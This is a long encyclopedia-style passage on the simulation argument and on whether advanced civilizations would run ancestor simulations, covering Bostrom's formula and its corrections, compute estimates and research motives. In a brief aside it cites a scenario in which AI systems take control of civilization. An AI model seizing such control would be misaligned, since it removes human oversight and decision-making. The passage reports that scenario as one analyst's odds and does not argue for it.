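# Whether advanced civilizations or superintelligences would run ancestor simulations

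## What an ancestor simulation is and what the question asks

An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of the mental lives of a civilization's ancestors, or of people much like them, detailed enough that the people in it are conscious. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) that a civilization with sufficiently advanced technology could run enormous numbers of these simulations, and that this limits what people today can consistently believe about the future and about themselves. If his simulation argument is sound, at least one of three claims must be true. One is that advanced civilizations almost never run many ancestor simulations. How likely that is depends on what such civilizations would want to do with their computers and what might stop them.

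The question concerns technologically mature civilizations, which have acquired most of the technologies that physics permits. Bostrom calls this stage "posthuman". Members of such a civilization may be humans, descendants of humans or AI systems. The argument does not depend on when civilizations reach maturity, which could be hundreds of thousands of years away.

Taken strictly, an ancestor simulation covers what Bostrom calls "the entire mental history of humankind", the inner life of everyone who has ever lived. But his abstract also speaks of simulations of a civilization's evolutionary history "or variations thereof", and his introduction of simulating forebears "or people like their forebears". Under this looser wording, a simulated past with different people and different wars still counts. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, keep the variations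 in their definition and add that the simulated brains must be fine-grained enough for conscious experience. This excludes a strategy game whose characters are not conscious, however large the game is. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a later article in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, treats "ancestor" as a marker of scale and complexity and attaches no importance to repeating the details of history.

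Simulators might also create people quite unlike their own ancestors. Bostrom (2025) accepts this in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* and explains that he concentrated on ancestors because the method is more solid for them. The argument requires people to reason about which of many similar minds they might be, and it is less clear how to do that when the minds differ greatly.

### The three alternatives

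Bostrom claims that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost all civilizations at humanity's level of development fail to reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilizations run many ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

If a fair share of civilizations reach maturity and a fair share of those run ancestor simulations, simulated people would vastly outnumber unsimulated people, because each mature civilization could run a huge number of simulations. A person with no evidence about which group they belong to should then think they are very likely simulated. Bostrom compares this step to reasoning about a gene sequence with no visible effects. If 60 percent of the population carries the sequence, someone who has never had a DNA test should be 60 percent confident of carrying it. Anyone who rejects the conclusion that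 they are very likely simulated has to hold that almost no civilizations mature or that almost no mature ones run ancestor simulations.

He puts the same reasoning into a formula:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to reach maturity.
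- f_I, the interested fraction, is the fraction of mature civilizations that want to run ancestor simulations, or that contain someone who wants to, has the means and is free to.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilization runs.

The product f_P × f_I × N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations per human-level civilization, including civilizations that run none. The 1 in the denominator represents each civilization's unsimulated history. If the product is 1, there is one simulated history for every real one, so half of all people live in simulations. A product of 99 puts the share at 99 percent. Bostrom estimates that N_I is extremely large, so f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is close to zero, and how close it must be depends on N_I.

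Bostrom and Kulczycki reported a mistake in the formula eight years later. The formula assumes that all civilizations have the same number of people before maturity. In a world with two civilizations, one might have 1,000 billion people and die out before maturity, while the other has one billion people before maturity and then runs ten simulations of its own history. Half of the civilizations mature and every mature one is interested in running simulations, so the formula puts the simulated share of people at 5/6, or 83 percent. The actual share is about 1 percent, because there are 10 billion simulated people and 1,001 billion unsimulated ones.

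Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs and say that either is enough. One assumes that civilizations that never run many ancestor simulations do not have astronomically larger populations before maturity than those that do. They show that the conclusion survives a gap of up to a factor of one million. If simulating civilizations have about 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion to exceed that gap. At a steady world population of 20 billion, a civilization would have to last some 100 million years without going extinct or reaching maturity.

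Their other repair compares only people at a matching point in history. They suggest ranking everyone in each history by how close their birth was to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor, then considering only the person who ranks billionth. Each history contains at most one such person, so the number of other people in it no longer matters. The repairs look sound, and the three alternatives stand as Bostrom first stated them.

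The formula does not determine which alternative is true. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to spread one's credence "roughly evenly" over the three, which puts about a third on each. That fits Bostrom (2009), *The Simulation Argument*, where he told a critic who had misread him that he believed we are probably not simulated. By 2025 he had stopped giving numbers. He now speaks of a "substantial probability" that we live in a simulation and wants each alternative to keep some non-negligible share of credence. He adds that people who hear the argument often find one alternative obviously true but disagree about which, and he thinks many of them are overconfident.

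### Two assumptions

The argument assumes substrate-independence, the idea that a conscious mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons if the system has the right computational structure. Bostrom needs only a modest version of this idea, in which replicating the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail would be enough for consciousness. That detail might extend, for example, to individual synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. He does not claim that every program that behaves like a human is conscious.

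Philosophers still dispute whether a simulated mind would be conscious. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues, following John Searle, that a perfect simulation of a mind need not be a mind, just as a perfect simulation of a kidney filters no blood. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that "simulation is not instantiation" cannot serve as a general objection, because the critic still has to name the structure that the computer lacks, whether biological, electromagnetic or of some other kind, and explain why consciousness requires it. The paper concedes that this does not prove that consciousness is computational. If it is not, nobody can run an ancestor simulation, so any discussion of motives for running one has to assume that consciousness is computational.

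The other assumption is that mature civilizations have vast computing power. Bostrom relies on designs that use only known physics, among them a rough estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. For the human brain he gives a range. Scaling up from the retina, a piece of neural tissue whose function engineers have partly reproduced, yields about 10^14 operations per second. Counting synapses and how often they fire yields 10^16 to 10^17. The cost of simulating everyone who has ever lived is then a multiplication:

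100 billion people × 50 years each × 30 million seconds a year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second ≈ 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations

Bostrom's paper gives the result as 10^33 to 10^36 operations, about a fifteenth of what its own factors produce. The error doesn't affect the argument, and 10^37 is a round figure for the corrected high end. A planet-sized computer could perform 10^37 operations in a hundred-thousandth of a second, so it could run the mental history of humankind 100,000 times in one second. A mature civilization might build a great many such computers.

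The figure for a single brain is the least certain part of this. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. He put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed below 10 percent. These estimates concern task performance, however, and a simulation that has to produce consciousness might need finer detail. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cites estimates from 10^15 to 10^30 in an earlier roadmap by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg.

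Ancestor simulations would still be feasible even at the top of that range. At 10^30 operations per second for each brain, one complete simulation requires about 1.5 × 10^50 operations, which would take a single planet-sized computer roughly five years. A civilization could run far fewer simulations at that rate, but with many such computers and millions of years, it could still run a great many.

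These estimates leave out the simulated environment because simulating brains is expected to take most of the computation. The simulators need to model only enough of the environment to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. They can omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in what an electron microscope shows only when someone looks. Critics sometimes calculate the resources needed to simulate a fully detailed universe instead. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza did so in 2025 and concluded that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that his argument never required a fully detailed universe. Simulators might reduce the computation further by filling part of the world with "shadow people", figures modelled only well enough to convince the conscious inhabitants.

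### Could they, would they, may they, should they

People who discuss ancestor simulations often conflate four questions: whether mature civilizations could run them, whether they would want to, whether anyone would be allowed to, and whether they should. Under the two assumptions, mature civilizations could run them. The other three questions remain open and bear on the second alternative in different ways.

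The second alternative is a prediction about what mature civilizations do, and Bostrom allows for two ways it could come true. Perhaps nearly everyone in nearly every mature civilization loses interest in running ancestor simulations, as adults lose interest in childhood games. Or plenty of people may want to run them, but "reliably enforced laws" prevent it. The label "interested fraction" is therefore slightly misleading, since a civilization full of people who want to run ancestor simulations does not count towards f_I if none of them is free to do so.

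Whether anyone should run ancestor simulations is a moral question, and answering it is not enough to predict whether anyone will. Someone can think it is a terrible wrong to create people who will suffer through plagues and wars and still expect mature civilizations to do it, or see nothing wrong with it and expect them never to bother. Morality affects the prediction only if it changes what people want or what their laws forbid. Bostrom points out that even if every mature civilization came to regard ancestor simulations as immoral, each would also need a social structure that could ban them effectively.

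The second alternative also concerns nearly all mature civilizations, not only humanity's future. Even if humanity's descendants all refused to run a single ancestor simulation, the second alternative could still be false, because other civilizations might run billions. Bostrom argues that if humanity did create ancestor simulations, that would be strong evidence against both early extinction and general abstention, and people would have to conclude that they themselves live in a simulation.

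Bostrom and Kulczycki set a very large threshold number of simulations and group mature civilizations that run fewer than this with those that run none, so a civilization that ran only a few for a museum would still count as abstaining. A civilization can count as interested even if simulation is not a common project, since one member with an interest in history and a great deal of private computing power could be enough. If the second alternative is true, practically no mature civilization contains such a person who is also free to act.

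## Why abstention would have to be nearly universal

Simulated people become the majority once f_P × f_I × N_I exceeds 1, so the interested fraction at which this happens is easy to find:

f_I > 1 / (f_P × N_I)

Suppose one in ten human-level civilizations reaches maturity (f_P = 0.1), and each interested civilization uses one planet-sized computer for one second, which is enough to simulate about 100,000 histories. Simulated people would then be the majority if more than one in 10,000 mature civilizations ran ancestor simulations. If each used the computer for a year, the threshold would fall to about one in 300 billion.

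A year on one computer is still a small commitment for a mature civilization, which Bostrom and Kulczycki point out might last for many millions of years and settle many millions of planets. The table gives the threshold for several levels of effort, all with f_P at 0.1. The last row uses the highest estimate for a brain, 10^30 operations per second.

| Computing time spent by each interested civilization | Histories it runs (N_I) | Threshold for f_I |
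|---|---|---|
| One planet-sized computer for one second | 10^5 | 10^-4 |
| One planet-sized computer for one year | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^-12 |
| A million such computers for a million years | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^-24 |
| The same, with the most expensive brains | 2 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^-11 |

A lower survival rate raises the threshold. If only one civilization in a million matured, one second of simulation by every mature civilization would not be enough, because it would produce only one simulated history for every ten real ones. If each ran simulations for a year, the threshold would still be only about 3 in 10 million mature civilizations.

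At these thresholds, half of all people are simulated. To keep the simulated share below 1 percent, f_I has to be about a hundred times smaller.

### Why a few exceptions are enough

*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* (Wehr 2017), an unpublished draft that checks the argument in formal logic, gives an example in which only one civilization runs simulations. If all populations are equal, the example could work like this: out of 10,000 human-level civilizations, 9,900 never mature, 99 mature and abstain, and one runs 10,000 simulations of its own history, which takes a tenth of a second on a planet-sized computer. Ninety-nine percent of mature civilizations have abstained, yet half of all people are simulated.

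Wehr objects that phrases like "extremely small" and "significant number" hide how much one quantity depends on the other. If interested civilizations ran only 200 simulations each, and one civilization in a hundred matured, abstention by half of the mature ones would prevent a simulated majority. Wehr suspects that most would run fewer than 200, because wealthy individuals would gain too little from the effort and most people would be appalled by the idea.

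Abstention would have to be nearly universal only if N_I, the average number of ancestor simulations that interested civilizations run, is large. But a planet-sized computer could run 200 of them in two thousandths of a second. Wehr thinks most of the effort would go into the intelligent labour of building a realistic simulation, and a civilization would do most of that work before the first run. After that, the number of runs would depend mainly on how long anyone stayed interested.

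Wehr also found a slip in the proof that the argument still holds if the populations of civilizations that simulate and those that don't differ by a factor of a million. With that gap and the 1 percent and 99 percent standards Bostrom and Kulczycki use, "many" has to mean almost a trillion simulations. One planet-sized computer could run them in about four months, so the correction matters less than it might seem to from such a large number.

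*Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard, 2020) reaches the same conclusion about exceptions by a different calculation, based on the share of a civilization's computing power that goes to simulating conscious minds. It finds that even where laws or taboos forbid such simulations, "infrequent infractions" would make the share of people who are simulated non-negligible.

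They also argue that this share probably stays below half. If simulated civilizations mature and run their own simulations, the original simulators have to supply the computing power for every level. Each level loses some of it to inefficiency, so the total number of simulated people cannot grow as fast as the simple formula implies. Bostrom replies that simulators could stop a simulated civilization from using too much computing power, or end the simulation when it begins to. The limit therefore applies only if simulators let their creations mature. Even then, a simulated share of 30 percent, for example, would be far from zero, and a few violators could be enough to produce it.

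### The convergence Bostrom has in mind

Bostrom concludes that the second alternative requires "a strong convergence among the courses of advanced civilizations". He sees two ways this could happen. Civilizations could lose interest in running ancestor simulations, or they could effectively outlaw them.

Bostrom thinks a general loss of interest would require a large change in motivation, because many people alive today would run ancestor simulations if they had the resources. If some people still wanted to run them, either laws would have to stop them or individuals would have to lack the computing power. In each case, mature societies would not contain what he calls "relatively wealthy independent agents" with the full range of human desires and the freedom to act on them.

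Different civilizations could abstain for different reasons, but each reason would have to hold with almost no exceptions. If half of them lose interest in ancestor simulations and the other half ban them, each explanation has to apply to almost every civilization in its half. A mixture of reasons is therefore no easier to believe than a single one unless the reasons overlap, so that a civilization not stopped by one reason would be stopped by another.

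### Independent choices and common causes

Many people find this degree of agreement implausible. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, gives the usual argument that every advanced civilization would have to decide against simulations and then enforce the decision. This seems unlikely because people already like simulating things for medicine, weather forecasting, logistics and entertainment. These examples are weak evidence, since none of them involves creating conscious people. Facal also quotes a calculation by the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks that, arguably, at least one in ten human-level populations will eventually create a thousand simulated populations each. That would give a hundred simulated people for every unsimulated one.

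The incredulity is justified if civilizations choose independently. If each of 1,000 mature civilizations had a 90 percent chance of abstaining, the chance that all of them would abstain is 0.9^1000, or about 10^-46. On average, 100 would run simulations, and with f_P at 0.1, a single civilization running simulations for one second would produce ten simulated histories for every real one. For an even chance that all 1,000 abstain, each would need about a 99.93 percent chance of abstaining.

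Now suppose that the civilizations don't choose independently, and that we are 90 percent confident that some fact leads every mature civilization to abstain once it discovers it. If there is no such fact, all of them run simulations. Each civilization is still 90 percent likely to abstain, but the chance that all 1,000 abstain is now also 90 percent, about 46 orders of magnitude higher than if they chose independently. The probability that a typical civilization abstains therefore doesn't determine the probability that all of them do.

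The number of civilizations does not refute the second alternative, because they could all abstain for the same reason. Every civilization with mathematics would agree that there is no largest prime number, because the same proof is available to all of them. We can infer from the number of civilizations that at least one would surely run ancestor simulations only by assuming that their reasons for abstaining vary independently, which is disputed.

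A common cause also has to stop nearly every civilization. Suppose again that we are 90 percent confident that the cause exists, but that it fails in one civilization in 100, independently, and each failure leads to simulations. The chance that all 1,000 abstain drops from 90 percent to about 1 in 26,000. If it fails in one civilization in 10,000, the chance is about 81 percent. So when there are many civilizations, a cause that stops most but not nearly all of them gives little support to the second alternative.

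Common causes could arise in at least two ways. Civilizations might all discover the same thing, such as a moral truth, a danger, or a better use for their computers. Or the process of reaching maturity might select for a trait that also discourages simulation. Facal proposes a cause of the second kind, arguing that only cooperative civilizations can build large simulations, that cooperation fosters altruism, and that civilizations tend to extend moral concern to more beings, eventually including simulated people. Such civilizations would be unlikely to create worlds full of suffering.

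Facal uses this to lower the probability that we live in a simulation, and he claims only that simulators would "most likely" be benevolent, which is too weak to establish the second alternative. If the tendency held in 99 percent of mature civilizations, one in 100 could still be an exception, and that is a hundred times the one-second threshold. To support a stronger claim, Facal would have to show that a civilization with a narrow moral circle would almost never mature.

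Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) take the objection from variety further in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*. They point out that the simulators of people like us could be entirely non-human, and they argue that if the universe is infinite, "many different approaches to simulations will be embodied". That seems right, but it shows only that exceptions exist. The second alternative concerns how common they are, and Turchin and colleagues allow that simulating civilizations may be extremely rare.

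In an infinite universe, the fraction of civilizations that simulate is not well defined, because those that simulate and those that abstain may both be infinite in number. Bostrom suggests using densities, by taking the proportion within a sphere around some point and finding the value it approaches as the sphere grows. Infinitely many civilizations could run simulations even if there were only one for every trillion that abstain. If each spent one second of computing on simulations, the people they simulated would be far outnumbered by people who were not simulated. A universe in which everything possible happens somewhere is therefore compatible with the second alternative, though the civilizations that simulate would have to be rare enough to offset the number of simulations they run.

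### If only one civilization ever matures

If only one mature civilization ever exists, perhaps that of our descendants, the interested fraction f_I is either 0 or 1. "Almost no mature civilizations" then means that this one does not run many ancestor simulations, which requires no agreement between distant civilizations. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance that it will run them is expressing uncertainty about whether f_I is 0 or 1, not claiming that f_I is 0.1.

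The second alternative is much easier to believe in this case, because a peculiarity of one culture, such as an odd religious doctrine or an early political decision, could be enough to make it true.

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, analyses a world with one base civilization. He combines extinction and abstention into a single hypothesis, that nobody ever runs simulations with conscious inhabitants, and compares it with the hypothesis that the base civilization does run them. He gives the two even odds and finds that the probability we are simulated is just under 50 percent, however many simulations there are. This result depends heavily on those odds, which he bases on a general principle of indifference rather than evidence about what civilizations want. With odds of nine to one against simulations, the same method gives about 10 percent.

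Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, also observes that our own descendants could run enormous numbers of simulations "even on a whim". In his toy example, someone supposes that she is not simulated. She gives a 90 percent chance that nobody simulates people like her and a 10 percent chance to a future with 100 simulated people for every real one. The expected ratio of simulated to real people is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, and Thomas argues that she should conclude that the odds she is simulated are at least ten to one.

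Thomas and Kipping reach such different answers partly because the person in Thomas's example is 90 percent confident of abstention on the assumption that she is unsimulated, while Kipping's odds come before any such assumption. She keeps that confidence even if the possible number of simulations is huge, because a huge possible number does not make it more likely that anyone will run them.

One civilization may still contain many independent decision-makers. How many of them would have to abstain depends on who controls the computers. Bostrom's figures assume a machine with the mass of a planet, which might belong to a government or a very rich individual. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard imagine technology that harnesses a billionth of the computing power physically possible in ordinary matter. A computer with the mass of a human brain, 1.4 kilograms, would then perform about 10^41 operations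 a second, roughly a seventh as many as Bostrom's machine. If every citizen owned one, billions of people could each run thousands of histories in a second.

A civilization that lasts longer also has more opportunities to run ancestor simulations. Suppose a civilization lasts a million years and in each century there is an independent 1 percent chance that someone runs many of them. The chance that nobody ever does is about 2 × 10^-44. For an even chance of permanent abstention, the probability per century has to be below about one in 14,000. As with the 1,000 civilizations, this calculation fails if the centuries are not independent. A permanent institution or set of values would link the centuries by settling the matter for all of them, but a policy that each generation could reopen would not settle it for later generations.

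### What a reason for abstaining has to achieve

Any proposed reason why mature civilizations would not run ancestor simulations therefore has to meet a demanding standard:

- It must reach almost every mature civilization. A reason that depends on human history or human psychology fails here unless other civilizations share the relevant feature, or unless there are no others.
- It must reach almost every agent with enough computing power. If most citizens find simulations pointless or cruel, a single enthusiast can still run them unless someone prevents it.
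- It must last. An abstention that ends after 100,000 years leaves the rest of a civilization's history in which to run simulations, and a year could be enough.

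## Scientific and historical research as a motive

Historians have only one past to study. Its records can at best show them what happened, not what would have happened if a ruler had died a year earlier, or how likely the actual outcome was. A civilization that wanted to know could simulate the past again with changes, and it would have to do so many times.

The philosopher Preston Greene writes in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that simulations that obey the laws of nature and let researchers vary the starting conditions would be "the holy grail for many forms of research". Researchers could use them to investigate what would have happened if things had been different, estimate how probable an outcome was by counting how often it recurs, and separate causes from correlations.

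Suppose the records show that countries in large alliances fight more wars. Alliances might drag countries into wars, or countries that expect a war might look for allies. Historians can't rerun the past to find out which, but a researcher with a simulation could dissolve an alliance in a randomly chosen half of the runs and compare how often war breaks out. Because the runs are chosen at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must be caused by the alliance.

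Historians already reason about alternative pasts without computers. To work out what would have followed a Confederate victory in the American Civil War, they have to explain which diplomatic, political and economic forces shaped the decades after the Union's victory. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) treats this reasoning as continuous with ordinary historical explanation and proposes using simulations as further evidence for causal claims. A simulation could follow millions of consequences of a change, far more than the few a historian can follow by hand.

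### The causes of the First World War

Greene's main example is the outbreak of the First World War. In June 1914 an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. A researcher who wanted to know how much the assassination mattered could simulate Europe without it. But one peaceful run would prove little, because the next might end in war. Greene concludes that the researcher has to run a very large number of simulations with varied starting conditions and look for trends.

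A historian might prepare 20,000 simulations of Europe in the spring of 1914 that differ in details the records leave open, such as private conversations and the weather on a particular day. The assassin kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand in half of them and misses in the other half. If a general war followed within five years in 70 percent of the runs with the assassination and 55 percent of the runs without it, the assassination would have made war more likely by 15 percentage points, but war would have been more likely than not in either case. To find out why, she could repeat the experiment with weaker alliances or slower mobilization plans.

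*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) uses a small version of this design, simulating the world wars with language models. It replaces the assassination with invented triggers of varying intensity and changes the countries' starting conditions to find out what could have altered the course of events.

Someone who only wants to experience the First World War needs one run, or a few. Research could therefore account for most simulated people even if it is a rare reason for running simulations. If 99 out of 100 projects were entertainment with one run each, and the other was research with 10,000 runs, research would produce 99 percent of the runs. But if a billion people each ran one private simulation, entertainment would produce far more runs than that research project. Greene claims only that we should not start by assuming that a simulation we might inhabit is more likely to be for entertainment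 than for research, since people today use simulations for both.

A research purpose also limits how much the simulators can simplify. Greene points out that if they made large changes to the laws of physics or to human psychology, the results would no longer be relevant to their question. A researcher who wants to know why statesmen went to war in 1914 needs simulated statesmen who make decisions as humans do, though whether they would also have to be conscious is a separate question.

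### Other things researchers might want to know

*Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, a 2023 report by the philosopher Bradford Saad for the Sentience Institute, describes a wide range of research that could use simulated societies. For example, researchers could estimate the chance of a nuclear war by simulating many variations of the twenty-first century and counting how many include one. They could also test whether climate disasters tend to lead to wars or pandemics, or try out a dangerous technology in a simulation before anyone builds it.

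Saad thinks simulations are especially promising for studying how a society's values change. The historical evidence is sparse, and nobody can experiment on whole populations over centuries. Researchers could start simulated societies with different mixtures of religious and secular values, or of respect for tradition and openness to change, and see which mixtures last. Simple social models have already produced surprising results. In 1971 Thomas Schelling found that agents with only a slight preference for neighbours of their own kind could turn a mixed population into a segregated one.

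Saad suggests using simulations for a more philosophical purpose, to test whether evolution could easily have given us different moral beliefs. Some philosophers argue that if it could have, our moral beliefs are true only by luck, if they are true at all. Researchers would simulate evolution under many conditions that produce human-like creatures and check whether the creatures' moral beliefs differ. These simulations would have to cover far more time than a simulation of 1914 and produce creatures capable of moral thought.

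AI systems might have their own reasons to study this period of history. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a future AI would want to explore its origins by simulating the time when people first built self-improving AI, under different starting conditions. Jenkins (2006) lists historical research and the testing of new forms of AI among the uses of realistic historical simulations in *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation?*, a message to an academic mailing list.

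Not all of these projects need many runs. Turchin and colleagues guess that people would run between ten and a few thousand simulations to confine and test an early AI, and that even a few could generate plenty of data for training one. Studies that estimate frequencies need the most runs, and Saad expects researchers to run large numbers of simulations for them.

### Simulating the future instead of the past

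*Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization* (White, 2015) asks why social scientists build psychologically realistic simulations today. White's main example is the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, who wants to connect models of society with models of individual minds. Sun's program CLARION gives each simulated agent drives, goals, and explicit and implicit knowledge. He has used it to study Adam Smith's "invisible hand" by simulating how apparently selfish habits can benefit everyone.

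According to White, the purpose of this work is to solve problems such as war and ecological damage. These problems involve economics, politics and psychology, so a policy that looks good in one field can cause trouble in another. Realistic simulations would let people see a policy's effects before adopting it. White argues that a civilization like ours may need such simulations to avoid destroying itself.

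If White is right, civilizations that reach maturity will tend to be those that learned to simulate people. Facal argued for the opposite effect, that reaching maturity selects for altruism and so discourages simulation. White's argument would make it harder to believe that nearly all mature civilizations abstain from simulating people.

White, however, expects simulations of possible futures rather than ancestor simulations, because "Wise men do more important things than replay fictions." The distinction matters less for a civilization at our stage than for a mature one. If people like us simulated the next 50 years, the simulated people would also be like us, but a mature civilization doing the same would simulate its own members, who might not resemble humans at all.

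Forecasters have a reason to simulate the past, since they can test a model by starting it at an earlier date and comparing its forecasts with what happened. But a mature civilization would probably choose its own recent past for such tests, because that would be more relevant to its future than 1914. White stresses that an efficient simulation contains only the complexity its purpose requires. His argument therefore supports simulation by civilizations still approaching maturity better than it supports ancestor simulation by mature ones.

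### Whether a superior intellect would need to run them

Bostrom raises the objection that ancestor simulations might have negligible scientific value to a mature civilization, which he finds "not too implausible given its unfathomable intellectual superiority". Such a civilization might already know the answers the simulations would provide, or not care about them.

A superintelligence could draw more from the available data than we can, but it could not recover data that no longer exist or foresee the result of a process that depends on chance. Saad adds that superintelligent systems would have too little computing power to calculate the exact future of a society from fundamental physics. They would have to approximate, and simulation is often a good way to do that.

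A civilization may be able to approximate the results of a simulation with less computation, though. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and a superintelligence might discover theories of society that work in the same way. These theories would probably work best for large-scale trends, such as population growth, and worst for events like the crisis of 1914, in which a few people's decisions may have determined the outcome. A civilization might also need simulations to develop and test the theories, so better theory might end the demand for research simulations only after the civilization had run a great many.

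Indifference is harder to rule out, since a civilization that has existed for a million years might find its first few thousand years no more interesting than any others. Yet great intellectual superiority does not generally end curiosity about simpler creatures, as people's study of trilobites shows. The simulations would also take little computing time, since a planet-sized computer could run 10,000 complete histories in a tenth of a second. Even research of very little value could therefore be worth doing, unless the civilization had other reasons not to run them.

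Saad gives rough odds for simulations run for any purpose, not only research. If large simulations with conscious inhabitants become feasible, he gives a 60 percent chance that people will deliberately run at least thousands of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that nobody will run that many, mostly because of scenarios in which AI systems take control and choose not to. These odds are weak evidence about mature civilizations in general, because they are personal judgments about humanity's prospects and count a simulation as large if it has as few as tens of thousands of minds.

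### Why historians could not replay the real past

Some historians might hope to use a simulation to recover lost details, such as what was said at a meeting that left no minutes. A faithful replay would need exact calculation and an exact starting state, which no archive contains. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) points out that even a mature civilization could not compute every physical event, so its simulations would be approximations and simulated history would differ from real history. Turchin and colleagues add that quantum uncertainty would prevent even the most detailed simulation from predicting the real world.

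Small errors matter because they can grow. If a discrepancy doubled every week, an error of one part in a billion would become as large as the thing being measured in about 30 weeks, since 2^30 is roughly a billion. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would give the historians only ten more weeks of accuracy. Nobody knows how fast errors grow in human affairs, but a slightly altered world would contain different people within a generation, because tiny differences in timing determine which sperm fertilizes an egg.

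Historians would therefore get samples of possible pasts. They could bring these closer to the real one by keeping only the runs that match the records, but the number of runs needed rises quickly with the number of facts to match. If there are 40 independent facts and each run has an even chance of matching each one, only about one run in a trillion will match them all. A planet-sized computer would produce about three matching runs a year. Researchers could avoid most of this computation by checking runs partway through, abandoning those that had diverged from the records and copying those that had not.

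Most of the people in these simulations would not have existed in the real past. They would still count as ancestors in Bostrom's looser sense, which includes variations on history. Being unable to replay history removes one reason for running ancestor simulations, but it gives researchers who want to know about the past a reason to run more of them.

### How many runs research would need

Each additional run adds less information than the one before. If an event has probability p and researchers estimate it from n independent runs, the typical sampling error is:

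√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an estimate ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many runs. The table shows the error for an event with a true probability of 50 percent. The last column gives the threshold for a simulated majority, again with f_P at 0.1. It assumes that each run covers all of human history and that each interested civilization runs only this study.

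| Runs | Typical error in the estimate | Threshold for f_I |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 percentage points | 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 percentage points | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 0.05 percentage points | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 trillion | 0.00005 percentage points | 1 in 100 billion |

A historian would seem to have little reason to do as many runs as the last row lists, because errors in the model would matter more than the number of runs long before that point. If a flaw shifts the estimated probability of war by one percentage point, the sampling error is already that small after 2,500 runs, and a million more would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Researchers could not easily detect the flaw, because they have only one real 1914 to compare with the model, and the outbreak of war that year does not refute an estimate of 30 percent.

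Other questions need many more runs. An outcome that occurs once in a million runs will occur about 100 times in 100 million, and the estimate of its probability will still typically be off by about 10 percent. Studying combinations of causes also takes many runs. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent make about a million combinations, so running each combination 10,000 times would take about 10 billion runs. A well-designed experiment could skip most of the combinations, unless the researchers wanted to know how all 20 conditions interact.

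Most studies, however, would not need complete histories. About 1.7 billion people were alive at any time between 1900 and 1914, so a simulation of those 14 years would contain about 24 billion years of human life. That is roughly half a percent of the 5 trillion years in Bostrom's estimate for all of human history. Running the simulation 10,000 times would produce as much human life as about 48 complete histories, and about one mature civilization in five would have to carry out a study of that size before most human life was simulated.

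Saad's variations of the twenty-first century would add more. With an average population of nine billion, 10,000 simulated centuries equal about 1,800 complete histories, which lowers the threshold to about one civilization in 180. If each interested civilization studied a thousand questions on that scale, the threshold would fall to one in 180,000. The number of research simulations therefore depends more on how many questions a civilization keeps asking about people like us than on how precisely it wants to answer any one of them.

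## Predicting rivals and other civilizations as a motive

A standard example in writing about AI is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an agent would have no interest in human history or in people for their own sake, but it could still have a reason to simulate them. Its paperclip total depends partly on what other powerful agents do, so it has to predict those agents, including any too far away to observe.

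In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) argues that a superintelligence would want to "multiply simulations to make optimal choices". He suggests that it might even create every possible simulation and select the best, as Leibniz's God surveyed all possible worlds before making one. No computer could run every possible simulation. A hundred yes-or-no choices make about 10^30 combinations, and a planet-sized computer that completes 3 × 10^12 histories a year would need about 400 million billion years to run them all. A superintelligence would have to run a sample instead. In *The Singularity*, his reply to Prinz and other commentators, Chalmers expects superintelligent beings to run millions of universe simulations at once, mostly unobserved, and collect the statistics at the end.

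Predicting other agents can require simulating the past, because what they want depends on how they came to exist. Other simulations that help someone choose are usually about the future, like the ones White describes, and a mature civilization's future may contain nobody like us.

### Estimating what distant civilizations want

Suppose a superintelligence is spreading through space and expects to meet another civilization eventually. How much it should put into weapons, and what it should offer in a bargain, depends on what the other side wants, but the superintelligence can't simply ask. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that if expanding civilizations exist, the nearest is probably at least 100 million light years away, because one would already have taken Earth if they were more common. At that distance, asking a question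 and getting an answer would take 200 million years, and a telescope would show the region as it was long before the civilization reached its present state.

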